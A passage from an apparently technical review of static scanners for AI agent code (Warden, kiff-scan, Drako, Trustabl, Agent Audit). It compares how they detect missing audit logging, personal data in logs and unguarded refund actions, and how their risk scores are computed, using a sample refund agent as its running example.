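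The scanner's maker also has a commercial interest in the results. An earlier release appeared as SharkRouter's *Warden*, and the reports on Langflow and autogen-core compare each project with SharkRouter's own gateway, which they give an estimated score of 91 out of 100. Readers can check individual findings against the code, but it is harder to check the choice of dimensions and weights that determines the score.

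### Logging outside the search area

The documentation for the ESLint rule is unusually open about cases it handles badly. It lists four of them as false negatives, meaning missed problems. For the refund agent in TypeScript, they would work out as follows:

| Where the logging is | Result of the rule | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| In a wrapper that calls `generateText` | No finding where other code calls the wrapper | Depends on the wrapper |
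| In a custom `auditLog.record()` before the call | Finding | Possibly everything |
| In middleware that handles every AI call | Finding | Possibly everything |
| After the call | Finding | The result, if the call succeeds |

Of the four cases, only the wrapper can leave a missing log unreported, which happens if it is in another package that nobody checks with ESLint. In the other three, the code does log and the rule reports it anyway, so these are false alarms. The documentation recommends configuring the names of custom loggers, but the only option it lists is `allowInTests`. For code that logs after the call, it recommends logging beforehand. That would satisfy the rule, but an entry written before the refund can't record whether the payment succeeded. The example of correct code on the same page is better because it logs the start, the completion and any error, although the rule requires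 only the first.

Warden's callback check can make the same kind of error. With Langfuse, a tracing service, developers create a `CallbackHandler` and pass it to the agent at run time. The handler receives LangChain's events even if `CallbackManager` appears nowhere in the code, and the run may start in a different file from the one that defines the agent. A check that requires that name in each file would report a gap. Warden's advice to add a CallbackManager may also be out of date, since LangChain's *raise_callback_manager_deprecation* documents a warning for chains that still use the `callback_manager` argument. For LangChain's JavaScript version, Sentry, a monitoring company, offers an integration that records tool executions automatically, so there is even less logging code to find near the agent.

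A nearby logging call can also satisfy the ESLint rule while recording too little. The line `console.log("Refund agent started")` passes, but it doesn't record the customer, the order or the amount refunded. CWE-778 also covers log entries that omit important details, so the TypeScript agent still has the weakness that the rule cites, even though the finding is gone. A stricter rule would have to check the logging call's arguments for the tool's name, inputs and result. With this SDK, it would also have to check inside each tool, because the model chooses the tools only after `generateText` has started.

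File-by-file checks can also report one absence many times. Of autogen-core's 44 CRITICAL findings, 38 are the same warning, that AutoGen executes code without Docker, a system for isolating programs. Warden attaches it to 38 files, including 22 tests and one file apparently about images. The single CRITICAL finding about audit logging is easy to overlook in that list. A check that applies to the whole project should produce one finding and list the files as evidence. The ESLint rule has a milder form of the problem, since a project with thirty direct calls to `generateText` and one logging middleware would get up to thirty false alarms with the same cause.

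### Following helper functions with kiff-scan

A scanner can deal with some wrappers by following the calls inside a function. *kiff-scan* does this for a related question. It doesn't look for logs. It looks for actions such as deleting data or moving money that a model can trigger without anything on the path that could refuse. Its method would suit a logging rule too:

1. It finds the functions that a model can call, for example those marked with `@tool`.
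2. It reads each function's body and follows calls to other functions in the same Python module, up to four calls deep.
3. If it reaches a consequential action, it searches the path for a decision, such as a call to `authorize()` or a decorator that requires approval.
4. It reports the chain of calls and the evidence it found. A check that comes after the action gets a mention but no credit.

Suppose the shop's developer moves the payment into a helper function and adds logging there:

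```python
def _pay(order_id, amount):
    log.info("refund requested: %s %s", order_id, amount)
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount)

@tool("issue_refund")
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
    """Refund a customer."""
    return _pay(order_id, amount)
```

A rule that checks only the body of `issue_refund` would report missing logging. A rule that follows calls as kiff-scan does would find the `log.info` line one call away. If the developer moved `_pay` to another module, the second rule would miss that line too. Both rules would also miss logging in callbacks and middleware, because the framework runs them around the tool and the tool's code never calls them.

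A logging rule would need to treat the order of events differently from a rule for permission checks. kiff-scan is right to give no credit for a permission check after the payment, because the check is useless by then. A log entry after the payment is useful because it can hold the result, and a good logging rule would look for entries both before and after the payment.

In the published test, Kiff-scan's developers labelled the expected findings by hand in 618 files from ten public repositories. The scanner reported 11 findings, all correct, and missed 6, giving a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.65 (11/17). All six misses had the same cause, a destructive call in another module. The developers warn against reading too much into eleven findings. If these were a random sample, a scanner with a true precision of only 0.76 would still have a 5% chance of getting all eleven right, but six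 come from one repository, so they are not. The figures also don't carry over to logging, where the names to match are different and less distinctive.

Matching by name caused errors in kiff-scan too. An earlier version flagged `select_dropdown` as destructive because "dropdown" contains "drop", so the scanner now compares whole words. A logging rule that searched for "log" would also match `login` and `catalog`. Even whole-word matching can't confirm that a function does what its name suggests. The scanner accepts an `authorize()` function that always returns True, and a logging rule of this kind would accept a `record_event()` function that does nothing. Kiff-scan also counts a check inside an `if` block that a caller can skip.

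On the Python refund agent, kiff-scan would almost certainly report `issue_refund` as money movement with no decision on the path, since it reports functions of that name in its own examples. It would not report the missing log, and adding a log wouldn't clear the finding.

### Logging more without exposing customers

In autogen-core, Warden reports that audit logging is missing and also flags six log lines as HIGH severity for possible personal data. All of these findings can be correct, because a program can log personal data and still omit the events an audit needs. But fixing the first means adding logging, while the quickest way to clear the other six is to delete the flagged lines. That would leave the audit logging finding in place, and the package would log less than before.

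Besides insufficient logging (CWE-778), MITRE's catalogue lists inserting sensitive information into a log file (CWE-532) and logging too much data (CWE-779). According to CVE Find's *CWE-778 Detail*, logging too much can cause the same problems as logging too little. A refund agent is exposed to all three weaknesses. Logging every customer message would leave fewer gaps but put personal details where many engineers can read them.

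Warden's check for personally identifiable information (PII) is titled "Potential PII/sensitive data logged via f-string". An f-string is Python text with variables inserted into it. If the check depends on that form, as its title suggests, it could flag `log.info(f"Refund {order_id}")` and pass `log.info("Refund for %s", customer.email)`, which exposes more. shoulder.dev documents a more careful rule for secrets in environment variables. It follows the value through the program and reports a HIGH finding if the value reaches a logging function. The same method could follow a customer's email address if someone specified which fields are personal.

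The ESLint rule's example of correct code logs a user's identifier and a hash of the prompt instead of the prompt itself. The hash lets an investigator confirm that a saved prompt is the one the model received, but it can't recover a prompt that nobody saved. Hashing gives little protection to short values such as order numbers, since anyone could hash every possible number and compare the results.

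For refunds, the shop can leave the customer's message out of the log altogether:

```python
log.info("refund requested", extra={
    "call_id": call_id, "order_id": order_id, "amount": amount})
```

A second entry with the same `call_id` would record the outcome. The order number can still be traced to a person, but only by someone with access to the order database, which the shop can restrict more tightly than its logs. The entries don't record why the agent granted the refund. If the shop needs the conversation to explain that, it can store the conversation separately, with fewer readers and a shorter retention period, and link it to the log by `call_id`.

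## Drako's search for any logging in a project

Drako is a free scanner for agent projects that runs offline on the developer's machine. Its maker also sells a runtime service that checks and records an agent's tool calls. Drako searches every Python file in a project for logging code, so it avoids the false alarms that scanners raise when they search only near the agent and the logging code is in another file. However, it accepts a single match anywhere in the project as enough. According to *AI Agent Security & Governance Platform*, the README of version 3.0.0, Drako has 97 rules in 16 categories. Three of them, COM-001, GOV-001 and CV-002, directly concern audit logs.

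Drako first inventories the project's agents, tools, models and permissions. It then applies its rules, works out which tools an agent uses, and calculates two scores. The governance score covers security and oversight, including logging. The determinism score covers settings that make an agent's behaviour repeatable, such as a fixed random seed, and missing logs don't affect it.

### Eight names in any Python file

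COM-001 has the title "No automatic logging" and HIGH severity. Drako's compliance page maps it to the record-keeping duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act and lists the names that the rule searches for:

| Name | What it usually refers to |
|---|---|
| `audit_log`, `audit_trail` | a project's own audit code |
| `structlog` | a Python library for structured log entries |
| `logging.getLogger` | the standard library's function for getting a logger |
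| `drako`, `with_compliance` | Drako's package and one of its functions |
| `GovernanceMiddleware`, `ComplianceMiddleware` | probably Drako's runtime components |

The rule reports a finding only if none of these names appears in any Python file. A developer can approximate the search with one command:

```bash
grep -rnE --include='*.py' \
  'audit_log|audit_trail|structlog|logging\.getLogger|drako|with_compliance|GovernanceMiddleware|ComplianceMiddleware' .
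```

In the refund project, it prints one line:

```text
./image_resizer.py:3:log = logging.getLogger(__name__)
```

The refund agent passes COM-001 only because of the image resizer's unused logger. If the shop deleted the file containing that logger, the project would fail the check even though the agent hadn't changed.

The rule can also make the opposite error. Suppose the shop does delete the image resizer, and its developer adds proper logging to the refund tool:

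```python
import logging
logging.basicConfig(filename="refunds.log", level=logging.INFO)

@tool("issue_refund")
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
    """Refund a customer."""
    logging.info("refund requested: %s %s", order_id, amount)
    result = payments.refund(order_id, amount)
    logging.info("refund result: %s", result)
    return result
```

This code logs an entry before and after each payment. But it calls `logging.info`, which works without `getLogger`, so none of the eight names appears and the documented rule reports that the project has no automatic logging. The list also omits Loguru, another Python logging library, and the tracing switches and services that can record tool calls without any logging code in the project.

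It is unclear whether a comment can satisfy the rule. Drako describes its analysis as based on syntax trees, which leave out comments, but the rule's list of names would also work in a plain text search. With a text search, the comment `# TODO: write an audit_log for refunds` would be enough to pass. A developer can check by scanning a project that contains only an agent and that comment.

### GOV-001 and CV-002

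GOV-001, "No audit logging configured", also has HIGH severity. Drako's rule reference gives no trigger pattern for it. The word "configured" could refer to the audit settings in `.drako.yaml`, Drako's configuration file, or the rule could search for much the same names as COM-001. The refund project has no `.drako.yaml`, so it would fail a check of that file but would probably pass a search for names.

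Drako's README requires every rule to have a positive and a negative fixture, which are sample inputs for testing the rule, so the pair for GOV-001 should show what it accepts as evidence of logging. The rule's source code should also be easy to find, since an earlier README, from when the scanner was called AgentMesh (not Solace's Agent Mesh), describes each rule as a Python class with its own `evaluate()` method. A user can also scan the refund project with and without the image resizer. If GOV-001 appears only in the scan without the resizer, the rule accepts the unused logger as evidence, just as COM-001 does.

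CV-002 applies only once a project has audit logging. It reports a MEDIUM-severity finding if the project isn't connected to Drako's platform, which would let log entries refer to policy versions. Such references are useful because if the shop lowers the agent's refund limit from 100 dollars to 30, someone who later investigates a 40-dollar refund needs to know which limit applied when it was made. The shop could also provide this information by keeping its policy in Git, a version control system, and writing the current version's identifier into every log entry. CV-002 as described would still report a finding, because the shop hasn't connected to Drako.

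A companion rule, CV-001, reports the missing connection itself with HIGH severity, whether or not the project has logs.

### What a missing log costs

Each project starts with 100 points. Drako deducts points for each finding, up to a cap for each severity:

| Severity | Points per finding | Cap | Findings needed to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRITICAL | 15 | 60 | 4 |
| HIGH | 8 | 40 | 5 |
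| MEDIUM | 3 | 20 | 7 |
| LOW | 1 | 10 | 10 |

With c, h, m and l as the numbers of critical, high, medium and low findings, the score is

100 − min(15c, 60) − min(8h, 40) − min(3m, 20) − min(l, 10)

and cannot fall below 0. There are two further caps, of 30 points for findings about particular frameworks and 25 for findings about determinism. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 75 to 89 a B, 60 to 74 a C, 40 to 59 a D, and anything lower an F.

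Consider a project that has no logging and no other faults. It fails both GOV-001 and COM-001, so it loses 8 points twice for the same absence:

100 − 2 × 8 = 84

That score is a B, which Drako describes as "Minor gaps, low risk". A project without a connection to Drako's platform also fails CV-001, which lowers the score to 76, still a B. That grade could easily make a team that depends on its agent's records feel safer than it is.

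A project with five other HIGH findings loses 5 × 8 = 40 points, which is the cap, so it scores 60 and gets a C. If it also lacks logging, it has seven HIGH findings, but its score is still 60.

If the developer then adds logging, the score can fall. GOV-001 and COM-001, which reported the missing logging, no longer apply, but the other five HIGH findings still deduct 40 points. If the project isn't connected to Drako, CV-002 now applies and deducts 3 more, lowering the score from 60 to 57 and the grade from C to D.

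The cap is meant to stop a long list of similar findings from dominating the result. It also means that a team fixing HIGH findings may see no change in its score until fewer than five remain. The list of findings is therefore a better guide to missing logs than the score.

Drako divides findings into vulnerabilities and recommendations, and only vulnerabilities lower the score. Both examples assume that every finding is a vulnerability. COM-001 does lower the score, according to the compliance page, but if GOV-001 were only a recommendation, the project with no other faults would get 92, an A. The examples also assume that each cap applies to the whole project. The READMEs describe the deductions as "capped per category", which could mean a separate cap for each group of rules. In that case, the missing log could still lower the score in the second example.

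### Two sets of deductions

Drako's compliance page gives a different scale, with deductions of 20, 10, 5 and 2 points for critical, high, medium and low findings. On that scale, a project that fails both GOV-001 and COM-001 would lose 20 points instead of 16, and the project in the first example would score 80.

Drako's code very probably deducts 15, 8, 3 or 1 points per finding, depending on severity. The scanning overview, both descriptions of the rules and the AgentMesh README give those numbers. Only the compliance page differs, with deductions of 20, 10, 5 and 2, and its sample report doesn't fit that scale. The sample project scores 72, a loss of 28 points, and fails Articles 9, 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act. Under the page's mapping, those failures require at least one MEDIUM and two HIGH findings, which would deduct 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 points on the page's scale. No combination of its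 deductions adds up to the remaining 3. On the usual scale, the same findings would deduct 3 + 8 + 8 = 19 points, and three more MEDIUM findings would account for the other 9.

The sample may be invented, so it does not prove this. Another sample, in the scanning overview, lists 3 critical, 5 high, 4 medium and 2 low findings with a score of 42. If all of these findings counted, the usual scale would deduct 99 points and leave a score of 1. Either many of them are recommendations or the numbers are only illustrative.

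The conflict may come from the documentation being generated automatically. According to the site's front page, Drako's *The Trust Layer for AI Agents* (2026), a documentation service generated the site on March 27, 2026, and the page still has an invitation for the owner to claim it.

Users can test which scale Drako uses by adding a non-empty `docs/` folder to a project that fails COM-003, a MEDIUM rule about technical documentation that such a folder satisfies. If the project has no more than four MEDIUM findings, its score should rise by 3 on one scale and by 5 on the other. If the score doesn't change, that would suggest that Drako treats COM-003 as a recommendation.

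### A fix that installs the vendor's product

At least two of the eight names that satisfy COM-001 belong to Drako itself, and the suggested fix uses both:

```python
from drako import with_compliance

crew = with_compliance(my_crew)
```

These lines clear the finding as soon as the developer saves the file, but they may not produce a record. According to Drako's package page for version 2.4.2, the audit trail requires an account, although the scanner does not. Drako's `govern()` function also wraps an agent in the same kind of runtime checks. Drako explains that if `govern()` finds no configuration or key for the service, it returns the agent unchanged so that the program doesn't crash. A shop that added `govern()` but never opened an account would therefore pass COM-001 with no record of any refund.

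The fix is more useful with an account. Drako's *Audit trail* lists what each entry contains, including the agent's identity, the tool's name and arguments, the policy decision and its reason, the policy version and the time. That covers most of what the shop needs. The list doesn't include the tool's result, so the shop would still have to ask the payment provider whether the 40 dollars was transferred.

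Drako's default settings are weaker than the rule's rationale calls for. Its compliance page refers to a retention period of at least six months, but the audit trail keeps records for only 7 days unless the developer changes `retention_days`. The hash chain that exposes altered entries is also off by default. If a customer complained after two weeks, the shop would have no record of the refund, even though it had passed the scan. Longer storage may cost money, since an older price list from AgentMesh included 365-day retention in a tier priced at $199.

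Other rules also favour Drako's customers. CV-001 requires a connection to Drako's platform, and MAG-001, a CRITICAL rule, requires a spending limit in `.drako.yaml`. If both count as vulnerabilities, a well-run project that has never used Drako starts with 100 − 8 − 15 = 77 points. It would lose the 15 points even if it already limited its agent's spending through its model provider.

Drako's vendor concentration rules flag projects that get their model, framework, cloud and governance tools from the same company, because an auditor tied to the vendor has little reason to report the vendor's faults. A similar conflict of interest arises when one company grades a project's logging and sells the product that improves the grade. A COM-001 finding may still be correct, since a project without any of the eight names may well have no application logs. The project can fix the problem with Python's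 own logging library, as long as it calls `getLogger` somewhere.

### The case for a simple rule

COM-001 gives the same result every time for the same code because Drako deliberately uses no language model to evaluate its rules. A language model might pass the refund project's logging in one run and fail it in the next, and developers tend to ignore a check that fails builds unpredictably. The change in result could also be hard to explain. A developer who doubts a COM-001 result can check it in a minute by searching the code for the eight names.

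Simple rules also run quickly. Drako reports that a full run of its 97 rules takes 2.1 milliseconds at the median, so a team can scan every change. The code never has to leave the developer's machine, which matters to companies that can't send it to an outside service.

These advantages don't make the results accurate. The README gives timings but no precision or recall. The refund agent passes COM-001 on every run, though it should fail.

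The promise of repeatable results also holds only within one version of the scanner. Older AgentMesh READMEs give totals of 33 and 60 rules, compared with 97 now, so the same code could get a lower score after an update. Drako's sample workflow for automated builds runs `pip install drako` without a version number, so it installs the latest release. A team that blocks releases below a certain score should pin the version and update it deliberately.

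COM-001 is most useful as a first check on a new project. If none of the eight names appears anywhere, someone should find out where the agent's records are supposed to come from. A pass provides almost no information about the agent, because most larger Python projects call `logging.getLogger` somewhere.

### Baselines and failed builds

A first scan of an existing project often produces 40 or more findings. Drako lets a team save them as a baseline, so later scans show only new findings. The score still includes the baseline findings, and `drako scan . --show-all` displays the full list. A baseline helps a team that wants to stop adding problems before it has time to fix the old ones.

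Drako identifies an old finding by a hash of the rule's identifier, the file's path and the relevant code. The hash leaves out the line number, so a finding doesn't become new when the code moves within its file. This works well for findings with a definite location in the code, such as a hardcoded password. COM-001 reports a missing log, which has no specific location, and Drako's sample output attaches it to `src/main.py` even though the rule covers every Python file.

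Suppose the shop has no logging, and its agent can only look up orders. The team accepts COM-001 in its baseline because lookups seem harmless. Later, a developer adds `issue_refund`, still without logging. COM-001 produces one finding for the whole project, and the baseline already contains it, so the scan shows nothing new about logging even though the missing log is now serious. Renaming `src/main.py` could make the old finding look new, because the path is part of the hash.

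A similar problem can arise with `--diff`, which limits the report to files changed since an earlier version. Deleting the image resizer would remove the project's only match for COM-001 and trigger a new finding. If Drako attaches that finding to an unchanged agent file, `--diff` would hide it.

According to Drako's command reference, only CRITICAL findings fail a build by default, so even a new finding about missing logs may not stop a release. COM-001 and GOV-001 are HIGH, so a team that wants to block releases without logs has to add `--fail-on high`. The sample workflow in the README uses `--fail-on critical` and a minimum score of 70. The project with no logging, which scored 84, would pass both conditions.

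### Which tools an agent can reach

Drako also labels tools by whether an agent uses them. It labels a tool REACHABLE if the tool is in an agent's `tools=` list, POTENTIALLY_REACHABLE if its name appears only near the agent definitions, and UNREACHABLE if no agent or task refers to it. Both tools in the refund project are REACHABLE because they are in the agent's list. If a program builds its tool list at runtime, for example from a database, Drako can't read the list and labels the tools POTENTIALLY_REACHABLE.

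The labels help a team decide what to fix first but don't change the score. An unused tool that runs arbitrary code lowers the score as much as one that an agent calls every day. Drako keeps reporting unused tools because a developer could connect one to an agent later.

As far as the documentation shows, COM-001 doesn't use this information. A stricter version could start from the tools labelled REACHABLE and follow their calls, as kiff-scan does. Logging in the image resizer would then no longer count, and the refund agent would fail the check.

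## Trustabl's risk score and the component each rule applies to

Trustabl first lists the components of a repository, then applies each rule to one kind of component. Drako's COM-001, by contrast, covers every Python file in a project, though its sample finding points to only one. Trustabl also publishes a severity, a confidence and a risk score for its rules, so anyone can check how a grade is calculated.

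### Building the inventory

Trustabl's *Architecture* describes a scan as a fixed sequence:

1. Trustabl walks the file tree, notes the languages and searches dependency files such as `requirements.txt` for known agent frameworks. It doesn't parse any code yet.
2. It parses the code into syntax trees and records each tool and agent with its file and line. It also links them, for example by noting that an agent's `tools` list contains a certain function.
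3. It loads the rules for the frameworks that it found.
4. It applies each rule to every component in the rule's scope.
5. It calculates scores from the findings.

A rule's scope is a tool, an agent, a subagent, a skill or the whole repository. Subagents are Markdown files that declare helper agents, and skills are Markdown files that declare packaged instructions. No listed rule for either concerns logs. Trustabl's *Policy index* numbers tool rules below 100, agent rules from 100 and repository rules from 200, with exceptions such as ADK-008, which applies to agents.

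Trustabl's CrewAI rules include none about logging, so a version of the refund agent for OpenAI's SDK makes a better example:

```python
import subprocess
from agents import Agent, function_tool
from shop import orders, payments

@function_tool
def look_up_order(order_id: str) -> str:
    """Return one order."""
    return str(orders.get(order_id))

@function_tool
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
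    """Refund a customer."""
    print("refunding", order_id, amount)
    result = payments.refund(order_id, amount)
    subprocess.run(["print_return_label", order_id])
    return result

agent = Agent(name="Refund clerk", tools=[look_up_order, issue_refund])
```

The `subprocess.run` line starts a separate program that prints a return label. Going by the rule titles in Trustabl's *OpenAI Agents SDK policy index*, a scan should produce at least these findings:

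| Component | Rule | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Tool `issue_refund` | OAI-010 | prints diagnostics to standard output |
| Tool `issue_refund` | OAI-012 | starts a subprocess |
| Agent "Refund clerk" | OAI-101 | has a tool that reaches the shell but no input guardrail |
| Agent "Refund clerk" | OAI-104 | has such a tool but doesn't use the SDK's sandboxed agent class |
| Repository | OAI-201 | uses default OpenAI tracing |

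The scope determines who has to fix what. The `print` line belongs to the tool, so one edit fixes it for every agent that uses the tool. An input guardrail, which checks incoming messages, belongs to a particular agent. According to Trustabl's README, two agents in one repository can have very different protections, so a single verdict on the repository would be wrong for one of them. Default tracing applies to the whole program, so it needs only one finding, however many agents share it.

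Some logging settings don't fit these scopes. OpenAI's SDK lets a developer turn tracing off for a single run, but Trustabl has no scope for runs. Its inventory also stores the use of default tracing as one true-or-false value per repository. If a repository holds two programs and only one uses default tracing, the value will be wrong for one of them.

The gap is larger for CrewAI. The settings `tracing` and `output_log_file` belong to the crew, and Trustabl's *Coverage* lists `Crew(...)` among the constructs that the scanner doesn't yet model. The scanner does capture every argument of `Agent(...)`, so the easiest CrewAI logging rule to add would be a check on `verbose`, which is weak evidence of a missing record.

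### A finding for the tool that prints

OAI-010 has low severity. *Print statements linter*, from the documentation for another code checker, thai-lint, advises against `print` because its output lacks the time, level and code location that a log entry can have.

But OAI-010 reports a tool that prints, not one that produces no output at all, so it isn't an absence rule. The shop could clear the finding by deleting the `print` line, which may be the only description of the refund that reaches the server's console. Replacing the line with a logging call would also clear the finding, and it would improve the record. None of Trustabl's listed rules would distinguish these two fixes, because none reports a tool without logging.

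An equivalent rule for Google's agent framework, ADK-009, also has low severity. Trustabl has no such rule for tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools in separate programs, although a stray `print` can do more damage there. In one common setup, the host program starts the tool server and reads protocol messages from its standard output, so a `print` could insert text into the message stream. That is a stronger reason for a finding than a missing timestamp. In this setup, the server's own logs should go to standard error, according to MCP's Python documentation.

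### A finding for tracing that is on

OAI-201 flags projects that use OpenAI's SDK with no custom trace processor configured, according to Trustabl's README. A trace processor is the code that receives traces and passes them on, and the default one sends them to OpenAI. The rule flags these projects even though they record every function call with its inputs and outputs.

The README calls this a project-wide gap but doesn't explain the harm. The concern could be that customers' details go to another company, or that the shop has no copy of its own. Calling `set_trace_processors()` replaces the default destination, which addresses both concerns. Calling `add_trace_processor()` adds a second destination, so the shop gets its own copy but OpenAI still receives the customers' details. Both calls configure a custom processor, so either should clear OAI-201 as the README describes it. The rule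 therefore makes more sense as a check that the shop has its own copy than as a privacy check.

Tracing to the default destination can also fail to produce a record. The exporter that sends the traces uses an OpenAI API key, according to its reference documentation. A team that runs the SDK with another company's model may not have such a key. Without one, its traces would probably never arrive, even with tracing on.

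A rule that demands tracing would disagree with OAI-201 about several setups:

| Setup | Rule that demands tracing | OAI-201, as described |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing on, default destination | pass | finding |
| Tracing on, custom processor | pass | pass |
| Tracing off, no custom processor | finding | finding |
| Tracing off, custom processor | finding | pass |

In the last setup, OAI-201 passes a project that produces no traces, because the environment variable that turns tracing off doesn't remove the processor from the code. The third row is less certain, because the rule's title, "Project uses default OpenAI tracing", suggests that Trustabl might not report a project with tracing off. If so, a developer could clear the finding by turning tracing off, which would leave no record. Scanning a small project with `set_tracing_disabled(True)` would show whether OAI-201 disappears.

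A rule that requires tracing needs to check where traces are sent as well as whether tracing is turned on. Even a project that passes both rules could have a custom processor that discards every trace, so someone still has to look for a stored trace of a real refund.

### Severity times confidence

Trustabl calculates the risk score of a rule as

risk = severity weight × confidence × 100

The weight is 0.15 for low severity, 0.40 for medium and 0.70 for high. The confidence is a number between 0 and 1. For three of the refund agent's findings and two other rules, the formula gives:

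| Rule | Severity | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAI-010, tool prints diagnostics | low | 0.15 × 0.65 × 100 | 9.8 |
| OAI-201, default tracing | medium | 0.40 × 0.80 × 100 | 32 |
| OAI-003, tool turns strict mode off | medium | 0.40 × 0.95 × 100 | 38 |
| OAI-016, TypeScript request without a timeout | high | 0.70 × 0.60 × 100 | 42 |
| OAI-012, tool starts a subprocess | high | 0.70 × 0.90 × 100 | 63 |

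A finding can score at most 70 if its severity is high, 40 if medium and 15 if low. OAI-010 ranks 31st of the 32 OpenAI rules, below the rule for a tool without a docstring, which scores 13.5. That order is reasonable for a tool that prints leftover debugging text but hard to defend for a refund tool whose `print` line is its only log, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

OAI-003 and OAI-016 score only 4 points apart but describe very different situations. Strict mode makes the model's arguments conform to the tool's declared format, and `strict_mode=False` is visible in the code. The missing timeout would be more serious if the finding is correct, but Trustabl assigns that finding a confidence of only 0.60. A high-severity finding scores lower than a completely certain medium-severity one if the high-severity finding's confidence is below 0.40 / 0.70, or about 0.57.

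Among the current OpenAI rules, sorting by risk gives the same order as sorting by severity first and then by confidence. The lowest high-severity score is 42, the highest medium score is 38, and every low-severity rule scores below every medium one. The margin between high and medium is narrow. If the weight for high severity were 0.60 instead of 0.70, OAI-016 would score 36 and fall below OAI-003.

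### One number or two

A team that can't handle every finding at once can use a single score to decide which to handle first. If the confidence is the true probability that a finding is correct, and the weight is proportional to the harm, then their product is proportional to the expected harm. Starting with the highest scores then removes the most expected harm in the time available, as long as each finding takes about the same time to handle.

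Snyk's *Why we rebuilt Evo AI model risk scoring* (2026) defends the same kind of multiplication for scores of AI models. Snyk, a security company, multiplies likelihood by impact so that neither can decide the score alone. Its likelihood is the measured share of attacks that succeed against a model, whereas Trustabl's confidence is an estimate of whether the scanner is right. A scanner can be right about a problem that is unlikely to cause an accident, and Trustabl's formula has no separate term for that likelihood.

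The argument for two numbers is that doubtful findings call for different work from certain ones. A developer can fix `strict_mode=False` at once, but a doubtful timeout finding first requires checking whether another part of the program already limits the request. The number 42 doesn't show that this check is needed, so a team that sees only the total may argue about the severity instead of checking whether the finding is true.

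Combining the two causes more trouble when the scanner couldn't check something. In *Control statuses*, NeuralTrust, another security vendor, counts a violated control at 100% and an unknown one at 30%, so with equal weights, ten unknown results count as much as three confirmed failures. NeuralTrust advises users to investigate a resource with many unknown results before trusting its score. Checks for missing logs often end in "unknown", so a merged score could make a project with unreadable settings look much like one with no records.

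Showing severity and confidence separately, and using their product only to sort the list, seems the best compromise. Trustabl comes close, since each finding has a separate value for each. Agent Audit also keeps confidence separate, in tiers.

However, Trustabl ignores confidence when deciding whether to fail a build, and returns a failing exit code for any finding of medium severity or higher. OAI-019, which looks for a safeguard against repeating an action in TypeScript tools, can therefore fail a build even though its confidence of 0.50 rates it as likely to be wrong as right. A project that keeps OpenAI's default tracing also fails, but a tool that prints its diagnostics does not cause a failure by itself.

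### Where the numbers come from

Trustabl describes its severity weights as "initial values pending corpus calibration". Its README calls the confidences heuristic and not yet calibrated against labelled code, so their two decimal places suggest more precision than they have. Because each rule has one fixed confidence, every OAI-010 finding gets 0.65, whether the `print` line reports a refund or a loop counter.

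Guidance from the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, treats confidence values assigned by experts as probabilities and recommends calibration exercises for the experts because people tend to be overconfident. The most direct way to check a scanner's confidence values would be to label a few hundred findings as correct or incorrect. If the 0.65 confidence value for OAI-010 is right, about 65% of that rule's findings should be correct.

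Trustabl's developers plan to measure detection quality on 20 to 40 labelled repositories. That would be too few for OAI-201, because a repository rule produces at most one finding per scan. Suppose all 40 repositories produced an OAI-201 finding and 32 of the findings were correct. The observed share would match the published 0.80, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 65% to 90%, which corresponds to a risk score from 26 to 36. In practice, many of the repositories would use other frameworks, so there would be even fewer findings.

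Trustabl tests each rule on at least one example that should trigger it and one that shouldn't. Like the ESLint plugin's tests, these don't show how often a finding is correct in a real project.

Trustabl's architecture document and policy index also give different severities for some rules. OAI-004, for a tool without a custom error handler, is medium in the architecture document and low in the policy index. OAI-008 has the same discrepancy, and OAI-110 is high in one document and medium in the other. For OAI-004, the difference changes the risk score from 10.5 to 28 and determines whether the finding fails a build. The rules are in a separate repository from the scanner, so one document may be older. A team can pin the version of the rules with `--rules-ref`, and each result records which version produced it.

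### From findings to readiness scores

Trustabl combines findings into a readiness score for each component, from 0 to 1, where higher is better. It adds up the products of weight and confidence, without the factor of 100, and divides the sum by 3:

readiness = max(0, 1 − sum / 3)

If the five findings for the refund agent are the only ones, the scores are:

| Component | Sum | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
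| `look_up_order` | 0 | 1.00 |
| `issue_refund` | 0.0975 + 0.63 = 0.7275 | 0.76 |
| "Refund clerk" | 0.595 + 0.30 = 0.895 | 0.70 |
| Repository | 0.32 | 0.89 |

OAI-010 lowers the readiness of `issue_refund` by only 0.03. A rule produces at most one finding per tool, so more `print` lines would not lower the readiness further.

For the project's score, Trustabl takes an average in which weaker components count for more. The weight of component i is

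wᵢ = 1 + 3 × (1 − readinessᵢ)

The four weights are 1.00, 1.73, 1.90 and 1.32. The weighted average of the readiness scores is 0.81, slightly below the unweighted average of 0.84.

If the shop improves its records by configuring a custom trace processor, OAI-201 disappears, but the project's score falls from 0.81 to 0.79 under the published formula. Trustabl creates a repository component only when there is a repository finding, so that component disappears too. Its score of 0.89 had been raising the average.

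An agent may score better if Trustabl can't read its settings. If a developer writes `Agent(**options)`, the scanner adds an informational finding, META-003, to report that its analysis of the agent is incomplete. Informational findings don't affect the scores, so an agent with hidden settings can get a perfect 1.00.

In May 2026, the project's score was the lowest score of any tool, on the principle that an agent is only as reliable as its weakest part. The refund project would have scored 0.76, and its tracing and missing guardrail would not have affected the score. The newer average includes agents and repositories, but it gives little weight to a problem that affects the whole project. If OAI-201 is the only finding, a project with three other components scores 0.97 and one with fifty scores 0.997, even though the default tracing affects far more agents and tools in the larger project.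 The build fails in both cases because OAI-201 has medium severity, regardless of the score.

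## Agent Audit's confidence tiers and benchmark

Agent Audit, the scanner that Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, calculates a confidence for each finding from the surrounding code and keeps it separate from severity. Trustabl instead gives each rule one fixed confidence and multiplies it by the severity. Agent Audit's developers also ran it on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities to measure how many it finds and how often it is wrong.

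### Four scanners and a rule engine

Agent Audit passes each file in a project to one or more of four scanners, depending on the file's type:

- PythonScanner parses Python code and follows untrusted values through each function.
- SecretScanner searches for keys and passwords with more than 40 text patterns, then discards placeholders and other harmless matches.
- MCPConfigScanner reads the configuration of MCP servers in nine formats.
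- PrivilegeScanner looks for excessive system rights, such as permission to run administrator commands without a password.

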